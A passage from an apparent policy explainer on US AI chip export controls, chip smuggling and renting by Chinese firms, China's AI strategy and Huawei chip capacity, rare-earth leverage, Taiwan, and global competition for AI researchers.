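The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Chips already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will address this.

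BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. It narrowed the cases in which a factory or packaging company can certify for itself that a Chinese customer's chip isn't a restricted AI chip. TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. BIS had asked Congress for power over remote access, which WilmerHale notes suggests the agency thought it lacked that power. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. If so, data centres across Southeast Asia have been breaking US law for years by doing what BIS had appeared to allow. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable".

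### How computing power still gets through

Renting has been the largest known route around the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that about a quarter of China's AI compute was rented abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put the share at over a third in April 2026 and at about a fifth in November, after building a new estimation model. It estimates that a third of China's compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models is rented abroad, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The chips that BIS licensed between December and May would equal three-quarters of that if they were all H200s and all reached China, so the government's licensing decisions could matter almost as much as renting.

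The rented chips are at least easy to find. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Some companies reacted before the rule came out. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In a typical scheme, a company in a third country legally buys servers containing the chips, then passes them on. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. Prosecutors allege that they sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers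 to a company in Southeast Asia, that many of these went on to China, and that the conspirators set up dummy servers to show inspectors.

An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese labs used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. BIS hasn't approved Blackwell chips for China, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them. The analysis can't show which, and renting them appeared to be legal until November.

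The largest current investigation is the Justice Department's inquiry into whether some of the Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, went to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had never knowingly allowed it and had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed the length of the supply chain, saying that the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

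Lawmakers weren't satisfied. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after inspectors were unable to check some shipments. But lawmakers who questioned Teter in a closed interview said he contradicted Huang on several points. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had denied it (*Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and introduced software to detect smuggled chips, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

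ChinaTalk doubts that BIS will enforce the new rule strictly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been accused of stalling a crackdown, and BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The recommender exemption could also become a large loophole. The operator of the two biggest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a single company with a short-video app, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether the same chips were also training a language model. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills to tighten the controls further, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

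### Why Nvidia and the government can want different things

Nvidia earns money from a chip no matter who uses it. If the chip helps the Chinese military or a Chinese lab, most of the harm falls on other people. Before the 2023 rules, China and the other restricted countries accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to argue for looser rules even if it fully complied with the existing ones.

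Chips are in short supply, so Nvidia can sell most of what it makes outside China, but it still has reasons to want the Chinese market. More buyers keep prices up, particularly if demand elsewhere slows. Some of its largest American customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips and may buy fewer from Nvidia in future. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips also write code for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei.

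Huang presents that last reason as a national interest too. He told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first, but that Nvidia had to be able to compete in China. He also said the company couldn't offer weakened chips there because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times. The two interests conflict most directly here, because a chip has to be good to win customers from Huawei, and better chips help Chinese labs more.

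Checking customers creates a similar conflict, because Nvidia can lose a sale if it checks thoroughly. In November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Under that rule, an operator with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the new BIS limit.

The government has mixed motives too. Its 25% share of H200 sales gives it a financial reason to approve them, and the payment doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. Trump also wants Nvidia to prosper. In November, he pressed its board to reinstate Huang, who had stepped down during the scandal over Megaspeed. On the day of the hearing, he wrote that Huang should be free to focus on "growing NVIDIA". Huang told the senators that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom.

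### Do the controls work?

The controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power than they want. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as many chips as there are in China's whole rented supply of large clusters. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Companies wouldn't try to buy chips on that scale, or pay smugglers for them, if they could get enough at home. By one estimate, leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals.

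It is harder to say how much this slows Chinese AI. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented computing power that the new rule stops puts China's supply of compute for frontier training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. BIS would therefore have to stop about half of it to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. Chinese models would probably be delayed less than that, because Chinese labs can also learn from published research and use distillation. But a lab that copies a stronger model still needs chips to run it for millions of customers.

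Huang's main objection is that the restrictions haven't slowed China down and have handed the Chinese market to local competitors. His argument is strongest over the long run, because Chinese companies that can't rely on American chips have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and experience to improve. The United States gains some months now, but China may later make good chips of its own, sell them to other countries and no longer be vulnerable to an American embargo.

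Supporters of the controls reply that China set out to make its own chips long before 2022, with a national chip investment fund dating from 2014, and would be unlikely to stop because Nvidia was allowed to sell more. They also argue that Huawei is held back mainly by a shortage of manufacturing equipment and memory rather than by a lack of customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip sold in China adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

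The second reply is persuasive for the next few years, while China's factories remain the bottleneck. It gets weaker as the factories expand, because Huawei will then need customers for its additional chips, and Nvidia could compete for those customers. Controls on chipmaking equipment determine how long China's chip shortage lasts, so they are at least as important as controls on the chips themselves.

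The cost to American companies also depends on the shortage. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, losing the Chinese market costs it less than the revenue it used to earn there. If the shortage ends, Nvidia will lose revenue that could have paid for research on better chips.

The frequent reversals may be worse than either a firm ban or open trade. The United States has blocked, allowed and taxed the same chips within a year, which gives Chinese companies good reason to buy American chips while they can and to prepare for losing access. The United States then supplies some of the computing power it meant to withhold, and still gives China a reason to stop depending on American chips.

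## How have China and other countries responded?

US export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own AI chips, and its government is spending heavily to do so. These chips are still much worse than Nvidia's, and China can't make enough of them. In the meantime, it wins users abroad by giving its models away, and it uses its control of rare earths to discourage Washington from tightening the restrictions further. Other countries have less to bargain with, and nearly all still need chips designed in the US and made in Taiwan.

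### What China is trying to achieve

Americans debating the race often assume that China shares the leading US labs' goal of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person, while superintelligence would far exceed human ability.

China's main plan for AI, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Sheehan notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the plan doesn't name AGI as the source of the changes it promises and says relatively little about frontier models. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said on a panel at Davos that the government understood the importance of AGI but put more weight on getting people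 to use AI.

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese companies compete instead on getting more from each chip, winning users, and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. China's shrinking workforce gives the government a practical reason to want robots.

The evidence for a race to superintelligence is more recent. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", but Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the plan lists general-purpose models separately. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the state and companies already divide the work, with the state building computing centres and funding research while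 firms like Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. It cites Alibaba's chief executive, who has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but this is weak evidence about the government because executives have their own reasons to talk this way. It is more telling that Zheng Nanning, a professor who works on AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by President Xi Jinping.

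Qian thinks Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, but not in its summary. Many leading Chinese scientists also expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, a slower route that suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

The Chinese labs' work may matter more than how anyone describes it. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. American labs are automating the same work because they hope AI will speed up AI research. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A company that only wants to sell a better coding tool may therefore end up close to where a company racing to superintelligence would be.

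Chinese government policy so far seems aimed more at self-reliance and wide use of AI than at reaching the frontier, though several Chinese labs are clearly trying to get there. A government with those priorities would lose less from a limit on the most advanced models than one determined to build superintelligence first. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reported in September 2026 that the Chinese government also wants to catch up before it considers slowing down. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

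### Steering companies away from Nvidia

China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, the chip that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell there, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers may use the H200s they order only inside China, but Beijing has told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so a company that obeys both rules cannot use the chips anywhere.

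The Chinese government makes exceptions when it needs to. It gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy American chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Officials also often ignore smuggling. Many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in gradually. It seems to want enough Nvidia chips to keep Chinese labs competitive, but not so many that Huawei loses its customers.

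Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share as a result. The bank UBS expects them to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Chinese AI would still depend partly on American chips, because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which the UBS figure leaves out. The Institute for Progress included rented and smuggled chips, and expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute made that forecast in October 2026, before the new US rule on renting.

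China's government also pays for much of the effort. A new national venture capital fund will put around $138 billion into AI, chips and quantum computing, according to King's College London. Local governments contribute too, and one on the outskirts of Beijing gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Even so, China spends less than the United States. State-guided funds put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to New York Times figures in Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*.

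### What Huawei and SMIC can make

These are Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026 for Huawei's Ascend chips, most of which SMIC now makes, and for Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |

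Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they are so much slower that their total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is only 1–2% of American production. This estimate is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American chip designers, not just Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the US restricted sales in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output works. Epoch AI estimates that just 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use Chinese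 high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source, its chip output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. A model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, fetching its parameters from memory for each token. Huawei therefore makes one version of the Ascend 950 with cheaper, slower memory for the first stage, and saves the high-bandwidth memory for another version, the 950DT, for the second stage.

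The other limit is lithography. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more errors. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips.

Errors are especially costly for AI chips because the chips are large. If defects fall at random, then roughly

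share of working pieces ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, used two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 cm² each, many of which had reportedly come from TSMC despite the export controls. For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced the size of each piece to about 4 cm², which makes them easier to manufacture but leaves room for fewer transistors. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

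Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This works well if each group of neighbouring chips can do most of its work alone, but data going to distant chips has to travel over crowded shared connections. Software is also a problem. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

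Running finished models is easier than training them. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The speed at which a chip moves data through memory often limits inference, and by that measure the 950DT may be as good value for money as Nvidia's B300.

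Huawei has moved the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. But Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects its advantage per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by next year. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by 2030, the computing power Huawei made that year would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. These forecasts assume that China can't buy or build EUV machines before 2030. If it could, SMIC's main handicap would start to disappear.

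Cheap electricity helps China use inefficient chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and needs 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 chip draws roughly half as much, not counting the rest of the server, and does the work of more than two H100s. But cheap electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that advanced chips and memory are still what limits China's computing power.

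### Winning users with free models

Most of China's leading labs publish their best models as open weights, and some of these models are close to the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it came out in July 2026, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

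Releasing open-weight models also helps Chinese labs get around part of the chip shortage, because whoever downloads a model has to supply the chips to run it. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure now helps Chinese models spread. This means a Chinese lab can reach millions of users without owning the hardware to serve them.

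The price attracts users even in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Downloaded models have another advantage for foreign governments, because nobody can switch them off from abroad.

Chinese companies hope to earn money from these users later by selling cloud services and technical support. So far, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Alibaba and Tencent can fund free models from their other businesses, but start-ups like DeepSeek and Moonshot can't, and have to keep impressing investors with new models. If the November rule leaves them without enough chips to train those models, they may have to charge for their best work or stop publishing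 it.

### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with uses throughout modern industry. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It has introduced several sets of export controls on these and other minerals since late 2024. The table shows three of the most important, parts of which China has since suspended:

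| Introduced | What China controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials: a ban on exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and can't sell to the US military |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium: a licence for each export | In force |
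| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China copied the method that the United States uses for chips by claiming control over foreign products that contain its minerals. Dysprosium and terbium go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use gallium and germanium. The American AI industry also buys many data-centre components from China, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings (Bloomberg, via NDTV).

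China has already used its mineral export controls to change American policy. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart mineral shipments. In late October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China would keep exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs. China's threats also helped stop a proposed US rule that would have put far more Chinese companies under sanctions.

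The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. China has extended its suspensions by only two months, so the United States has to consider what it could lose each time it tightens chip policy. But tighter chip policy doesn't automatically end the suspensions. The US rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Five days later, China still extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing may be saving its response for the January talks, or it may have decided that losing rented Nvidia chips doesn't justify a new trade war.

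The next test could come soon, because the United States announced on 25 November that it plans to impose a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington can either bargain with China over technology or strictly enforce the chip controls, and predicts that it will do some of both.

Using this leverage also weakens it over time. Each threat to cut off rare earths gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, just as chip bans encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But new refineries take years to build, so China's advantage will probably last through the current negotiations.

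### Countries between the two powers

The Gulf states have energy and capital, and want a business that will outlast oil. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips each, if they met security requirements. The Gulf states gain early access to scarce chips and a share in a growing industry, but they depend on Washington for every large order and on peace in the region. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

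The European Union is planning up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. European companies and researchers could then train large models under European law, on computers that no foreign government could turn off. All five would need about 500,000 chips in total, roughly what Nvidia sells in a month. Europe would still have to buy those chips from American designers, even though Dutch machines are essential for making them.

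India is concentrating on access to computing power. Its government committed about $1.25 billion to the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, partly to rent chips to start-ups and universities at subsidised prices. This helps them build models for Indian languages, which foreign companies may neglect. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also investing tens of billions of dollars in Indian data centres. India has plenty of engineers and a huge market, but it relies on American companies for both chips and cloud services. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have capped India's chip imports and showed how easily the US government could restrict them.

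Malaysia and Singapore are in the most awkward position, because they need American permission to import chips and Chinese customers to fill their data centres. Their position has also brought them investment. Companies have spent over $30 billion on data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Chinese customers with American chips, according to Mint. Malaysia has land, good relations with Beijing and many Chinese speakers, while Singapore is home to some of the companies that own the chips.

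The November rule has made some data-centre operators change their plans. The day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Operators who can't find new customers may have to cut prices, and some people in the industry expect a few to smuggle their chips into China instead. Trade figures suggest that some chips are already being smuggled through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

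In theory, countries like these could get better terms by threatening to buy from Huawei. When Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, the US government hurried to make a counteroffer. But Huawei has few chips to sell. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said the company had no plans for large-scale exports because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. For the next few years, most countries that want a large AI data centre will have to buy American chips.

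### Taiwan

Close to 100% of leading AI chips come from Taiwan, according to Lawfare. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 62%, well below the usual figure of about 90%, probably because its definition of "advanced" covers more kinds of chip.

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. An invasion could destroy Taiwan's chip factories, and a blockade alone might stop them, since Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The damage would go far beyond AI, because industries that use chips directly in their products account for almost $6 trillion of the world's economic output.

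Taiwan's importance may also protect it. Many analysts have argued that China wouldn't attack the source of chips that its own economy needs, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Lawfare suggests that export controls could be weakening this protection, because China has less to lose from a war if it already can't buy Taiwan's best chips. However, China still buys many of Taiwan's less advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies as the US economy.

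A war over Taiwan could reduce the American advantage in AI chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips but do less harm to production in mainland China. American labs would then lose most of their supply of new chips, while Huawei could still get some from SMIC. TSMC's factories in Arizona would make up for only part of the American loss. The United States would keep the chips it already had, so its advantage would shrink only gradually, over several years.

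Chipmaking brings Taiwan enormous export income and gives the United States a strong reason to protect it. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and for most of the chip designs it manufactures, and on ASML for its machines. The US government wants more of the factories in the United States, which would make the world's chip supply safer but give the country less reason to defend Taiwan.

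## How do countries and companies compete for AI researchers?

Governments can block chip shipments, but much of an AI lab's knowledge is in the heads of its researchers, who can change jobs or move abroad. To keep them, labs have to offer high pay and ambitious projects, which usually means moving fast. But because researchers are hard to replace, they also have some power to demand caution.

### Why a few thousand people matter

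Published papers rarely list the methods that failed or explain how to tell within hours that a training run is going wrong. Researchers learn this mainly by training large models, and only companies with tens of thousands of chips can give them the chance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Probably only hundreds of people have led runs on that scale, though nobody has published a count.

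An AI researcher's value to a lab grows with the lab's compute budget. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and one researcher finds a way to get the same results with 2% less compute, that idea is worth $200 million a year, far more than even a very high salary.

Researchers can also take their ideas with them when they change jobs. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Taking code or documents is illegal, but researchers will still remember which approaches failed.

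Researchers also carry their skills across borders. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. He then returned to China, where in 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

### Where top researchers train and work

The most complete recent data come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the education and employers of about 40% of those authors. They didn't record where anyone was born, so they used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in.

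The table also includes 2019 figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which are based on a much smaller sample of 675 authors.

| Share of NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
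| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China has overtaken the United States as a place where AI researchers work, mostly by keeping its own graduates. The Carnegie Endowment percentages imply that only about one in twenty researchers working in China earned their first degree abroad, compared with about two-thirds of those working in the United States. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, the 2025 sample has 30 with a Chinese first degree working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. That ratio doesn't count Chinese researchers who return home.

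The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States probably grew between 2022 and 2025, because the conference accepted roughly twice as many papers. The falling American share therefore doesn't mean that researchers are leaving. People with first degrees from China make up a larger part of those authors than they did three years earlier. China now trains so many researchers that it can keep most of them and still supply American labs.

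Chinese researchers who have already settled in the United States tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were in other countries. But the ten included Yang and another start-up founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

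Younger researchers seem more willing to return to China. Among those who left China to study, the share who returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to figures from The Economist in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. Ma attributes the change partly to American visa restrictions and partly to better jobs in China, where pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

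Conference papers are better evidence of how many able researchers each country can draw on than of who can build a frontier model. The leading labs keep much of their best work secret, so their staff may be missing from the sample. The top institution was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, a change that may partly reflect Google publishing less.

Smaller countries can do well too. South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates, more than China does, and two Singaporean universities have entered the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of the top 20 institutions. Europe keeps only 60%, and Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the ranking. India's share of top researchers has also fallen, and fewer of its top researchers work in the United States than before.

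### Visas, travel limits and grants

The US government has made it more expensive to hire from abroad. Since 21 September 2025, employers have had to pay $100,000 to bring in a worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled jobs, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. President Trump has extended the rule until September 2027, but two federal courts have blocked the agencies from enforcing it. While the government appeals, officials have begun approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*.

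The $100,000 H-1B fee has had a large effect on hiring from abroad, but apparently not much on the leading AI companies. Petitions for workers outside the country fell by 91% in the first eight months, according to Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*. Companies also have to register candidates for an annual lottery, and Infosys, an Indian outsourcing firm, cut its registrations by 91%, compared with 32% at Microsoft and 16% at Apple. Bodley (2026) found in *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* that some of the 30 most valuable American start-ups are hiring more H-1B workers. A company that pays a researcher millions can easily add $100,000, but a small start-up may not be able to. The government also began favouring better-paid applicants in the lottery, so the fee may not explain the whole change.

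Many foreign AI researchers avoid the $100,000 H-1B visa fee because they are already in the United States as students when a company hires them. A proposal from August 2026 would end this exemption by charging about $103,000 for almost every new H-1B visa, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026). Since May 2026, most people on temporary visas have also had to return to their home country to apply for permanent residence, as Mint's *H-1B visa registrations see 38% drop; Green Card petitions next?* reports. A Chinese researcher who goes home to apply can't be sure of getting back in, which makes a long career in the United States a riskier choice.

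China is trying to attract foreigners while making it harder for some of its own experts to leave. Its K visa, which began in October 2025, lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. The government also offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The language barrier, limits on free expression and China's closed internet may still put people off.

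In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. According to InfoCom, China has since adopted rules that let officials stop citizens from leaving for months or years if those citizens break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. These limits may keep knowledge in China, but they give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return.

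Other governments hope to recruit scientists whom the United States discourages. The European Union launched its Choose Europe programme in May 2025 with €500 million for 2025–27, the United Kingdom created a £54 million fund to bring in research teams, and Canada set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit over 1,000 researchers. US applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose from 60 in the 2024 round to 169 in the 2026 round, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*. Those figures cover every field of science, and many applicants will not move.

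It is too early to judge most of these policies. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025, before the H-1B fee or the K visa existed. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many had also chosen where to study or work years earlier. A fall in the number of new doctoral students would take several years to affect the number of experienced researchers.

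### Pay offers and whole teams

Competition between companies became much more expensive in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years.

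Companies also hire whole teams, whose members already know how to work together. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had been planning to buy, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business days later. Deals like this let a company hire the people it wants without a full takeover, which regulators would be more likely to examine.

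In response, OpenAI gave special bonuses to about a thousand researchers and engineers in August 2025. Universities and small start-ups can't match such sums, so the competition concentrates talent in the companies that already have the most chips. Money doesn't always keep people, though. At least two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta's new lab went back within weeks.

Much of this pay comes as company shares, which gives staff a financial reason to want fast growth. OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. They had many reasons to support him, but a planned sale of employee shares also depended on the company staying intact.

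### Can recruitment reward responsible companies?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that competition for researchers can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a company adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose it for that reason. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

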